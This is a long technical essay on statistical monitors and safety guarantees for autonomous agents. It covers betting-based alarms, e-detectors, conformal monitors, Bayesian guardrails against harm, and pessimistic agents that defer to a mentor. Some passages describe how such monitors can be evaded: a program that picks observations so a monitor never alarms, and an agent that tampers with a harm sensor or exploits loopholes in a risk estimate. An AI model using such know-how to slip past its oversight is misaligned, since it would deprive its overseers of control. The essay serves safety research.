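The universal test again divides a false-alarm budget α, here among all computer programs. The model must be a single probability distribution that a computer can calculate. The test numbers the programs and lets each one print records of observations that should set off an alarm. Records from program j count only until their total probability under the model would exceed α/2^j. The test raises the alarm if the observations match a counted record from any program. Its false-alarm rate is at most α because the programs' shares of the budget add up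 to α.

This test covers far more than the i.i.d. ones. It eventually sets off the alarm in any world whose law a program can calculate, provided that an infinite record would reveal with certainty whether it came from that world or from the model. This works because some program on the list compares the probabilities that the two laws give to the record so far. The test therefore catches the gusts that strike only during landings, and motors that wear out according to a calculable law, provided the effect on the record does not fade away.

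The test cannot reliably detect a world that departs from the model only once. Suppose a strong gust is certain on step 100 and everything else follows the model. The model gives that gust a probability of 1%, so a rule that raises the alarm for a strong gust on step 100 has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the total chance of a false alarm may not exceed 1.8%, the designer can include such a rule for one step but not for two, and the fatal gust could come on any step. Even a rule for the correct step would raise the alarm only when the gust arrived.

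The test also faces a practical obstacle because no algorithm can fully compute it. A computer can run more and more of the programs and report any match it finds, but it can never confirm that there will be no match, because some program may print the relevant record only after another billion years. The alarm can therefore come long after the observations that justify it. Engineers could run a version with a time limit, but it would no longer be universal. Suppose a monitor computes an evidence score whose average cannot rise under the model. At each step, at least one possible observation leaves the score no higher. A simple program can keep choosing such observations, and the monitor will never detect the world that program creates.

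For stationary processes, too, a test may exist without being computable. *Uniform Testability Implies Asymmetric Testability* (2026) considers pairs of hypotheses for which a single sample size can make both error rates small under every law. It proves that such pairs also have tests that keep the false-alarm rate within a fixed limit at every sample size and miss only finitely many times under each alternative. In the proof, these tests may hold a verdict between updates, and the update schedule may be uncomputable.

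## Monitors that bet against the world model

Universal tests show what a monitor can achieve in principle, but a drone needs an alarm rule that a small computer can run at every step. Kurečka and colleagues, like many other researchers, base their rule on gambling. An imaginary gambler bets against the world model at odds the model sets, and the monitor raises the alarm once the gambler has won enough.

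### From the stake to the alarm

The gambler starts with a capital of 1. Before each step, the gambler sets a payoff for every possible observation. The payoff for the actual observation then multiplies the capital. No payoff may be negative, so the gambler cannot go into debt. The average payoff under the world model must be 1, so the bet is fair if the model is right.

In the drone's world model, a strong gust comes on 1% of steps. A gambler who suspects that the true rate is 5% could choose a payoff of 5 for a strong gust and 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, for a step without one. Under this model, the average payoff is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1. The gambler loses about 4% of the capital on each calm step and multiplies it by five on each strong gust. Three strong gusts in the first ten steps would leave the gambler with about 94 times the starting capital.

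The safety proof also covers worlds where strong gusts are rarer than 1%. In those worlds the average payoff is below 1, so the bet does not favour the gambler in any world the proof covers.

Statisticians call the capital of a gambler who bets at fair odds a *test martingale*. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) uses this capital to measure evidence. The more money the gambler has made, the stronger the evidence that the odds are wrong. The monitor raises the alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 if α is 0.001.

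The false-alarm guarantee comes from *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the model is right, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To prove it, suppose the gambler stops betting once the capital reaches 1/α. Not betting is equivalent to a bet that always pays 1, which is also fair, so the average capital after n steps is still at most 1. Let q be the probability that the capital has reached 1/α by then. The runs that reached 1/α contribute at least q/α to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. Therefore q/α ≤ 1, so q ≤ α for every n.

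The bound on q is the same for every n, so it holds however long the monitor runs. An operator can check the capital after every step without weakening the bound, whereas each repeat of a 100-step gust count adds another chance of a false alarm.

Ville's inequality says nothing about misses, since even a gambler who never bets satisfies it.

### The alternative behind each bet

A miss rate depends on which bets the gambler makes, and every bet against a single law is in effect a guess about how that law is wrong. Let P(x) be the model's probability of observation x, S(x) the payoff, and Q(x) = S(x)P(x). The values of Q are never negative, and they add up to 1 because the average payoff under P is 1. So Q is a probability law, and the payoff is the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x). In testing by betting, Q is called the bet's *implied alternative*. For the drone, the payoff of 5 on a 1% event implies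 a rate of 5%.

The same holds for a whole run because the payoffs multiply. After n steps, the capital is the probability of the record under the implied alternative divided by its probability under the model. A designer who chooses a betting strategy is therefore choosing a particular way the model could be wrong, whether or not they think of it that way.

Even the old gust count is a bet that four or more strong gusts will occur in 100 steps. It multiplies the stake by about 54 if they do and loses everything otherwise. Its implied alternative is a world in which four or more strong gusts are certain.

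A bet can have a good average payoff in the real world and still be useless. In Kurečka and colleagues' windy line of cells, moves to the right succeed 95% of the time, while the world model allows at most 85%. One fair bet pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip. Its true average payoff is about 1.12, but the first slip loses all the capital, because the bet assumes in effect that slips never happen. Another bet pays 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip. If the agent always moves right, this bet multiplies the capital by 20 in about 67 steps.

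The long-run result of repeated bets depends on the average logarithm of the payoff, called the *growth rate*. (Logarithms here are natural.) If the growth rate is positive, the capital grows exponentially in the long run, and the number of bets it takes to reach 1/α is about log(1/α) divided by the growth rate. If it is negative, the capital shrinks towards zero.

A designer would gain nothing by trying to avoid guessing with a monitor that does not bet. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) proved in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* that for any test with a false-alarm bound for an unlimited run, a test built from capital processes like these does at least as well. Kurečka and colleagues sharpened the result for models that give a range for each probability. For any valid monitor of such a model, some single gambler raises the alarm at least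 as early on every record the model allows.

Some null classes are so large that no single gambler can profit from any error. The monitor can then track several gamblers, each betting against a different part of the null class, and use the smallest capital among them as its evidence. If the true law belongs to one of those parts, the evidence never exceeds the capital of the gambler betting against that part, which averages at most 1 whenever the monitor stops. The evidence therefore also averages at most 1, which makes it an *e-process*, and an alarm at 1/α again has a false-alarm rate of at most α.

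### What happens when the guess is wrong

Suppose the drone's gambler always backs 5%. If the true rate is 5%, the growth rate is

0.05 × log 5 + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.99) = 0.0805 − 0.0392 = 0.0413

With α at 0.001, the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 1,000, whose logarithm is 6.91. This takes about 6.91/0.0413 = 167 steps on average. The last gust usually carries the capital past 1,000, so the exact average is somewhat longer, but no more than about 206 steps.

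This can hardly be improved. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that any test certain to eventually reject a distribution needs, on average, at least log(1/α) steps divided by the relative entropy between that distribution and the null class. For a true rate of 5%, the relative entropy is also 0.0413, so no such test can average fewer than 167 steps.

If the true rate is 2%, the model is still wrong and the safety proof does not apply. But the growth rate is now

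0.02 × log 5 + 0.98 × log(0.95/0.99) = 0.0322 − 0.0404 = −0.0082

The capital tends to zero, and the alarm can come only from an early lucky streak. Ville's inequality also limits the chance of such a streak. Raise the capital to the power 0.266. At a true rate of 2%, the average factor by which this new quantity changes at each step is

0.02 × 5^0.266 + 0.98 × (0.95/0.99)^0.266 ≈ 0.99999

This is just below 1, so the new quantity behaves like the capital of a gambler with slightly unfavourable odds. The original capital reaches 1,000 only if the new quantity reaches 1,000^0.266, or about 6.3. The probability that this ever happens is at most 1/6.3, or about 0.16, so with probability at least 0.84 the monitor never raises the alarm, however long the drone flies.

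| True rate | Growth rate of the 5% bet | Steps to alarm | Steps if the gambler had backed the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.0082 | Probably never | 1,765 |
| 3% | 0.0083 | 835 | 525 |
| 5% | 0.0413 | 167 | 167 |
| 10% | 0.1238 | 56 | 48 |

The gambler breaks even at a true rate of about 2.5%. The growth rate of the gambler's wealth equals the relative entropy between the truth and the model, minus the relative entropy between the truth and the alternative implied by the bet. The bet therefore makes money in the long run only if the implied alternative is closer to the truth than the model is. At a true rate of 2%, the two relative entropies are 0.0039 and 0.0121, so the gambler loses money even though the model is wrong.

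A gambler who backs a constant rate also loses money on gusts that strike only during landings, because their average rate is exactly 1%. A gambler who bets only on landing steps and backs a rate of 20% would gain 0.43 per landing step and raise an alarm after about 16 of them, or about 320 steps of flight. But the designer would again have to think of landings beforehand.

### Spreading the capital over many bets

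The gambler can back several alternatives at once, for example by using half the initial capital to back 5% and half to back 2%, then playing each half separately. The total is still the capital of a fair game, so Ville's inequality applies unchanged. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) observe that a strategy works similarly if it adjusts its bets as data arrive, with each bet "implicitly targeting a different alternative".

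The price is easy to calculate. If a bet starts with a share w of the capital, its own winnings have to reach 1/(αw) to set off the alarm without help from the others. This adds log(1/w) to the evidence it needs. For the 5% bet at a true rate of 5%, the figures are these:

| Share of capital w | Extra evidence log(1/w) | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 167 |
| 1/4 | 1.4 | 201 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 502 |
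| 2^−100 | 69.3 | 1,850 |

A share of 2^−100 is less than one part in a million trillion trillion, yet the alarm takes only about eleven times as long. Four equal bets on 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% would also solve the problem at a true rate of 2%, where the alarm would come after about 2,120 steps instead of probably never. The monitor would still miss true rates between 1% and about 1.4%, because the model is closer to those rates than any of the four bets is.

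A continuous spread of bets can close such gaps. Wang, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies*, consider i.i.d. readings between 0 and 1 and a model that specifies only their mean. A gambler who always stakes the same fraction of the capital on the model's mean being too low loses everything if that mean is too high. Several standard strategies spread the capital over many fractions or learn the fraction from past readings, and their capital grows without limit whenever the model's mean is wrong. These strategies are practical examples of the power-one tests that theorems prove to exist.

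Taken on its own, the choice of shares is not an assumption about the world. The false-alarm bound does not depend on the shares, and a badly chosen share delays the alarm without preventing it. A designer can give a share to an error without believing that the error is at all likely, although the shares of the current capital are calculated in the same way as a Bayesian's posterior weights.

If the monitor must meet a deadline, the designer again has to assume that the error is covered by a finite list of bets. Suppose the drone must detect a rate of 5% within 500 steps. In that time, the 5% bet gains about 20.6 in log capital. Reaching the alarm threshold takes 6.9 of this, and the remaining 13.7 is enough to make up for starting with only about one 900,000th of the capital. The shares add up to 1, so at most about 900,000 bets can each have a share that large. For errors as easy to detect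 as this one, the designer can therefore list several hundred thousand bets, far more than anyone would write by hand. The list must be much shorter for errors that are harder to detect. A bet on 2% gains less than 2 in 500 steps, so on average it cannot reach the threshold even if it starts with all the capital.

On the windy line of cells, the coordinate-based monitor that raised the alarm after about 350 steps was a mixture. The best fixed bet of its kind needed 175 steps, and a gambler who knew the true wind needed about 130. A monitor that learned the wind separately for every cell and direction took about 2,100 steps, because it could not use what it learned in one cell to bet in another. Kurečka and colleagues prove that their mixture's log capital trails that of any fixed bet of the same kind by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, and that also grows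 with the number of features the bets use.

Tests of the mixture covered 925 cases from 23 simulated environments, with α at 0.05 and 300 runs of 10,000 steps per case. When the model was wrong and a gambler who knew the truth raised the alarm, the mixture missed 5.0% of runs, compared with 15.8% for a monitor based on a standard score for predictions and 21.5% for one that learned each transition separately. The true miss rates are presumably higher, since these figures exclude runs in which even the informed gambler raised no alarm. In the grid environments, bets based on coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs the mixture detected, though the designers had supplied the information that wind depends on direction.

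### Changes at an unknown time

The example so far assumes that the model is wrong from the first step. If the model is right at first, the gambler steadily loses money. At a true rate of 1%, the 5% bet has a growth rate of −0.0247 per step, so after 1,000 steps the gambler typically has less than a fifty-billionth of the initial capital. If the rate then rises to 5%, winning back the losses and reaching 1,000 takes about 766 steps instead of 167. Better strategies lose more slowly, but Wang and colleagues prove that all the standard ones go bankrupt with probability one when the model's mean is right and the readings vary.

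Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by letting a new gambler join at every step with a capital of 1. The monitor raises the alarm when the gamblers' total capital reaches a threshold c. It can update this total without tracking each gambler separately, by adding 1 to the previous total at each step and multiplying the result by the new payoff. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. A close relative, CUSUM, follows only the richest gambler.

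The total is no longer a test martingale, because one unit of new money arrives at each step. Under the model, its average value when the monitor stops is at most the average number of steps taken. Shin and colleagues call any evidence process with this property an *e-detector*. The total is at least c at a false alarm, so if the model stays right, the average time to the first false alarm is at least c steps. This is weaker than Ville's guarantee, because a false alarm may be certain to happen eventually if the monitor runs forever.

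Over a flight of 2,000 steps, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2,000/c, a limit of the same form as in Ramdas's theorem about a single change. Setting c at two million keeps that chance to at most 0.1%. If the gust rate rises to 5% during the flight, the gambler who joins at that moment needs about 350 steps to raise the alarm, whether the change comes at step 10 or step 1,000.

The false-alarm guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the time of the change after seeing the readings. Detection still depends on what the gamblers bet on. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that usually lost in the 2010–11 season. They defined the old regime as an average points difference of −1 or lower and a real improvement as an average above 1. With c at 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, their monitor detected the improvement during the 2014–15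 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. They had to specify what would count as an improvement, but not when it would happen or how the scores were distributed.

### Betting against the i.i.d. assumption

Many detection guarantees, including those of the universal tests, assume i.i.d. readings. A gambler can bet against that assumption too, but the null class then contains every i.i.d. law, and no gambler who sees the readings themselves can profit. The solution is to show the gambler Vovk's ranks of strangeness, scaled from 0 to 1, instead of the readings. The ranks have the same distribution under every i.i.d. law, so the fair odds are known even though the law is not. The capital of a gambler who bets on the ranks is a *conformal test martingale*.

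Strictly speaking, the test checks for *exchangeability*, which is weaker than being i.i.d. and means that every ordering of the readings is equally likely. For infinite sequences of ordinary data, exchangeability means that one law is chosen at random at the start and the readings are then i.i.d. under it, so the monitor cannot detect that random choice.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, used such a monitor to decide when a prediction program needs retraining. The program learned to predict the quality of white wines from their chemistry and then received red ones. The gambler divided the capital between betting on high ranks, betting on low ranks and not betting, and redistributed 1% of it among these options at each step. The monitor raised an alarm when the capital reached 100.

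The designer still has to define "strange", and this choice greatly affected how soon the alarm came. When strangeness was the distance to the nearest wine in the training data, the median alarm came at the 29th red wine. When it was a neural network's prediction error, the median was 55. When it was a support vector machine's absolute prediction error, the median was 720, and in at least a quarter of the runs no alarm came within 1,000 red wines. The false-alarm guarantee was the same in all three cases.

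A gambler who backs only high or low ranks gains nothing if the ranks cluster at both ends and still average one half. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) adds bets that profit from such a pattern. In another version of the wine experiment, the extra bets shortened the median delay from 86 wines to 83 at a threshold of 100, and from 165 to 141 at a threshold of one million. The extra bets also have a drawback, which the paper calls the "jumping tax". Combining four kinds of bet with five stakes each gives 625 combinations, so the right one receives only 1/625 of any capital the gambler redistributes. The paper reduces this effect by letting each kind of bet adapt separately.

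Some changes leave the ranks evenly spread, so no bet on the ranks can succeed. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs an example with two correlated quantities, each with a starting mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measure of strangeness was the ideal one for predicting the second quantity from the first. Shifting the means to (2, 2) raised the gambler's capital above 10^255. A much larger shift, to (20, 10), had no effect on the ranks because the relation between the two quantities stayed the same. Predictions of the second quantity also stayed accurate, so the missed change was harmless for that purpose. A second measure of strangeness, sensitive to the means themselves, would detect the shift but could miss other changes.

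### Whether monitoring the monitor ends the regress

Adding a monitor for the i.i.d. assumption seems to begin a regress. The first monitor's detection guarantee depends on i.i.d. readings, and the second monitor detects only some departures from that assumption. A third monitor could detect others, and so on.

The guarantee against false alarms can fail in a similar way, because Ville's inequality limits a monitor's false alarms only if the odds are fair when nothing is wrong. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that forecast 96 steps ahead and correct themselves using their own past errors. A conformal test martingale monitored the same errors. With α at 0.05, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real data with no added disturbance. The real data may have changed on its own, so Han and colleagues also ran a simulation in which nothing changed and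 the forecasts were scored against the true law.

In that simulation, Ville's inequality would allow an average of at most three alarms in 60 runs. Two or three of the 60 runs produced an alarm when each forecast was scored against fresh data, but 58 or 59 did when successive forecasts were scored against overlapping stretches, as in real use. Successive stretches share 95 of their 96 values, so one bad score tends to follow another and the scores are not exchangeable. Scoring only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in the simulation.

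The self-correction also made real changes harder to detect. Within 96 steps of a lasting change, the errors of the corrected forecasts looked normal again, while those of the uncorrected forecasts stayed high and would have given a monitor a clearer signal. The experiment tested forecasting rather than control, but a robot that adapts its model while it runs could make changes harder to detect in the same way.

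For false alarms, the regress of assumptions can be stopped. The monitors of Kurečka and colleagues take their odds from the world model's prediction for the next step, given everything so far. They do not require independent readings or a stationary world. Their false-alarm guarantee therefore depends only on the hypothesis under test, correct inputs and correct software. Han and colleagues' monitor needed a further assumption because it had no such model of its scores.

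The regress does not end for misses, but it becomes simpler. A designer can run two monitors together by giving each half of the false-alarm rate, which adds log 2, or about 0.7, to the evidence each needs. At the growth rate of the drone's 5% bet, this delays the alarm by about 17 steps. A tower of monitors is therefore equivalent to a single monitor with more bets, and every level relies on the same assumption that if the model is wrong, at least one bet will grow fast enough to raise the alarm before harm is done.

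No set of bets makes this true in every world. The fatal gust at step 100 still comes without warning, and even the gust is weak evidence against the world model. A fair bet on a 1% event returns at most 100 times the stake, so a gambler who had staked everything on a gust at that step would end with a tenth of the capital needed for an alarm.

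## Conservative priors over ways the world can be

A monitor lets the main controller act until enough evidence against the world model has built up, which may be too late. A Bayesian method can restrict actions before that evidence arrives. The designer starts with many theories of the world, including dangerous ones, and the system takes an action only if the chance of harm is low enough under every theory that is still plausible. For example, if a plausible theory predicts a fatal gust at step 100, the drone will not be in the air at that step, even if it has had no warning of the gust.

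### A bound from the theories that are still plausible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. Its analogy is a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee voted on whether an action was dangerous, the majority could overrule that member. The committee can avoid this by adopting the most pessimistic member's estimate of the danger, which may be too high but is never too low. Real theories differ in credibility, so the method uses only those that are plausible enough.

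In the theorem, a theory is a probability law for the whole sequence of observations, together with a chance of harm for each action in each situation. There can be infinitely many theories, as long as the designer can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each has a prior weight, and the weights sum to 1. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies every theory's weight by the probability that theory assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The observations need not be independent or stationary.

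The system then ranks the theories by their current weight. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its weight, divided by the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it, is at least a chosen threshold. With weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.09 and 0.01 and a threshold of 0.05, the first three theories are in the set and the fourth is not. A guardrail rejects an action if any theory in the set assigns it a probability of harm above a limit C.

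Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The *true-theory weight* is the prior weight of the theory that is in fact correct. The theorem requires that

threshold < δ × true-theory weight

If so, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm at every step and for every action is at most the highest chance that any theory in the plausible set predicts.

The proof shows that the true theory's weight is unlikely to fall far. Let w be its current weight, P(x) the probability it gave to the next observation x, and M(x) the weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories gave to x. The new weight is w × P(x)/M(x), so 1/w is multiplied by M(x)/P(x). If the true theory generates the data, the average of this factor is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that 1/w ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is then at most δ. So with probability at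 least 1 − δ, the weight never falls below δ times its starting value, which is above the threshold, and the true theory stays in the plausible set.

Bengio and colleagues also show that this limit can hardly be improved. A false theory may be certain of the first observation while the true theory gives it probability δ, and the two may agree from then on. In that case, the observation occurs with probability δ, and when it does, the true theory loses almost that whole factor at once and never recovers it.

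The theorem limits the chance of harm from each action. Over a whole run of n steps, the chance of harm is at most δ + nC. To match the drone's bound of 0.0001 for a flight of 1,000 steps, a designer could set δ to 0.00005 and C to 5 × 10^−8.

A simpler version applies to i.i.d. observations. After enough data, the system only has to consult the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, so an accident could happen before then.

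The plausible set can usefully include theories that the observations so far cannot distinguish. In one theory, the variable for harm might mean that harm has occurred, and in another, that a sensor has recorded harm. Both theories fit the data equally well until the recording fails. With a low enough threshold, the set contains both, so the system can avoid tampering with the sensor if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

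### How cautious the system has to be

Suppose each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior weight, and the true theory takes 100 bits to describe. Its weight is then 2^−100. If δ is 0.01, the threshold must be below 0.01 × 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−33.

Some false theories still drop out fairly quickly at this threshold. If strong gusts come on 1% of steps, a theory with a 5% rate that starts with the same weight as the true one stays plausible for about 3,000 steps. A theory with a 2% rate lasts about 24,000 steps. Until a theory drops out, the drone has to act as if gusts might be as frequent as that theory predicts, which is inconvenient but bearable.

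The difficulty comes from theories that agree with the truth until a disaster. Suppose a prior gives weight 0.9 to the ordinary wind model and 0.0001 to each of 1,000 other theories. The nth of these matches the ordinary model until step n, when it predicts a gust certain to destroy any drone in the air. To cover all of them with δ at 0.01, the threshold must be below one in a million. The nth theory loses no weight relative to the ordinary model before step n, so it is still plausible when the gust is due. The guardrail therefore keeps the drone on the ground for all 1,000 steps. Raising the threshold to 0.001 would let the drone fly, but the theorem would no longer cover any of the gusts.

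The only monitor with a bounded miss rate in every world was one that always raised the alarm before harm was possible. The Bayesian guardrail's threshold determines how far it moves toward that behavior, and a threshold of 8 × 10^−33 moves it very far. At that threshold, a theory that fits the record as well as the leading one stays plausible even if its description is 106 bits longer. Naming any step up to the billionth takes only 30 bits, so a theory can specify that the very next step is fatal and still be well within that limit.

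### What happened in the experiments

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The bandit had ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features added to the reward. All 1,024 possible lists had the same prior weight. The bandit exploded if a reward exceeded a set level, so the agent's search for high rewards also risked an explosion. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each.

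The guardrail rejected few actions when the threshold was near 1, and explosions were frequent. With the threshold near zero, it rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. At intermediate thresholds, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the predicted harm over all theories. The theorem requires a threshold near zero, below about 0.00005 with 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 0.05.

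At high thresholds, the bound held much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for actions that were not very dangerous. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a high threshold usually underestimated the danger. A good overall success rate can therefore hide errors on dangerous actions, where they matter most.

Many agents died even when the guardrail used the true theory, with its limit C set to 0.1. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, about 93% of agents would die within 25 steps.

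Later work has kept the Bayesian approach but not this bound. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that maintains a posterior over theories and gives more weight to simpler ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for that system's predictor. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

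Their main theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. They argue that both factors should be small if training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. But the theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by the real world, and they treat whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards as a separate question. The posterior also averages over theories, so a theory with weight 0.001 that predicts an action is certain to cause harm adds only 0.001 to the estimated probability of harm. By contrast, the 2024 guardrail would reject that action if the theory was in the plausible set.

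### An agent that respects precedent

The 2024 theorem builds on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an idealised agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent takes the most probable world models until they cover a fraction β of the posterior. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. It can also defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. It defers more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more, and always when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

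The safety theorem covers unprecedented events. For any event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, though the mentor might. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

To prove this, Cohen and Hutter use a doctored copy of the true environment. In the copy, everything is the same until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Evidence cannot separate the copy from the original before the event, so the copy keeps its share of the weight. As long as it is among the models the agent considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that this protection ever fails is at most

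(1 − β) / (prior weight of the copy)

If the copy's weight is 2^−100 and the acceptable failure probability is 0.01, then 1 − β must again be below about 8 × 10^−33.

Cohen and Hutter think small weights are less of a problem than they appear. If the mentor makes the first N decisions, the agent can use the resulting posterior as its new prior, and the true environment may have gained a large weight by then. This helps with only part of the problem, because the ratio between the copy's weight and the original's does not change until the event happens. If describing the event takes 30 bits, that ratio is about 2^−30, so β still has to be within about 10^−11 of 1 even if the true environment has nearly all the weight.

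The theorem also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter call this assumption "innocuous" if the models include every semicomputable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event. If a mentor has already flown a drone into a power line, the theorem does not rule out the agent doing it again.

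### A prior over every computable world

Ray Solomonoff proposed such an all-inclusive prior in 1964. It weights each world by the chance that a universal computer running a program of random bits would produce it, so a world that takes k bits to describe has a prior weight of about 2^−k. Every world whose law a program can calculate has a positive weight, including worlds with gusts only during landings and worlds with a fatal gust at step 100. The assumption that the true world is in the set becomes very weak, because it requires only that some program, of any length, describes that world.

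This does not settle how large the true-theory weight is. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program for the real world, and changing the programming language can add a fixed number of bits to every description. An extra 300 bits would multiply the true-theory weight by about 5 × 10^−91, and the threshold would have to fall by the same factor.

The method also can't be run as stated, because Solomonoff's prior, like Martin-Löf's universal test, is not computable. An approximation could be computable, but the theorems would then need a bound on its errors. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask how to ensure that an agent does not learn to exploit loopholes in an imperfect estimate of risk.

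Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get more out of the universal prior. Real rewards in their design lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. An agent that has grown used to good rewards therefore has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. Whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. They prove that the agent's own policy never triggers an event before a mentor does if

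L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a fixed constant.

This guarantee has no failure probability and does not depend on the true-theory weight. Ebtekar and Cohen assume that the true environment is in the prior, but only their theorem about performance uses that assumption. The safety proof uses only the agent's own expectations, which the universal prior supplies for every possible record of observations, so it holds in any world, computable or not.

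This theorem moves the assumption about the world to the mentor, so it does not refute the relocation argument. An event here is a pattern in the record and the next action, such as flying over water for the first time. The theorem guarantees that the agent will not be the first to do such a thing, not that nobody will get hurt. If a mentor flies the drone at step 100 and the fatal gust strikes, the theorem is still true. The mentor must therefore be safe in the world as it actually is. Since a mentor is a kind of fallback, this requirement is the third premise of the relocation argument.

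The mentor would also have to make many decisions. The theorem applies even to the trivial event "another step has passed". If L is large enough to cover events that take 30 more bits to describe than that one, the mentor has to make every decision for about the first 2.4 million steps. The number of later interventions has a limit, which grows in proportion to L and also depends on the true-theory weight. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones.

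### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software seldom have grounds for a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing a convenient one adds unjustified assumptions. When a system has failed rarely or never, those assumptions can determine the result.

Their alternative is *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds, among the priors consistent with them, the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, credit the idea to Bishop and colleagues (2011). Strigini, Povyakalo, Littlewood and others developed it further, partly for systems that shut down nuclear reactors.

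Suppose an assessor gives probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that a system has no faults and so never fails, and has no view about how the other half of the probability is spread. The system then completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. How likely is its failure rate to be above 0.01?

The worst prior puts the whole remaining half just above 0.01, because a system with a higher rate would be less likely to produce a clean record. At a rate of 0.01, the probability of 1,000 successes is 0.99^1000, or about 0.000043. For a perfect system it is 1. Bayes' rule gives

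(0.5 × 0.000043) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.000043) ≈ 0.00004

For a failure rate above 0.0001, the probability of a clean record is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905. The same calculation lowers the initial probability of 0.5 only to about 0.475, because a system that fails once in 10,000 trials usually gets through 1,000 without failing.

| Failure rate above | After 1,000 clean trials | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
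|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | below 10^−40 | below 10^−400 |
| 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.00005 | below 10^−40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.475 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |

An operator may care more about whether the next 1,000 trials will also succeed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a general formula for such predictions, which gives a probability of at least 0.83 in this example. The worst prior for this claim differs from the earlier one. It puts the remaining half of the probability at a failure rate of about 0.0009, because systems with a much higher rate would probably have failed already and those with a much lower rate would probably survive the next 1,000 trials. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim can be optimistic for another.

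The initial 0.5 is a lower bound on the prior probability that the system never fails. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of faults after long use. The assessor would then lower the figure somewhat for prudence. The figure matters mainly where the data are weak. If 0.1 would have been more accurate than 0.5, the worst-case chance of a failure rate above 0.01 is still only 0.0004, but the worst-case chance of one above 0.0001 rises from 0.475 to 0.89.

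The calculation also assumes independent trials. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this by giving some probability to the possibility that failures come in clusters. Let θ be the belief that the system is perfect, φ the belief in clustering, and b the failure rate in question. As clean trials accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the rate is below b never rises above

θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ)

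When θ is 0.5, φ is 0.1 and b is 0.0001, the limit is about 0.83, even after a billion clean trials. A perfect system can produce the same clean record as one whose trials all succeed or all fail together.

The effect is stronger if the assessor believes only that the failure rate is very low, not that it might be zero. In one of their examples, the assessor is 75% confident that the rate is at most 0.00001. As trials without failures accumulate, confidence that the rate is below 0.0001 first rises and then falls. In the worst case, the most likely explanation for a long enough record without failures is that something is wrong with the trials. They may be too easy, or the testers may be overlooking failures.

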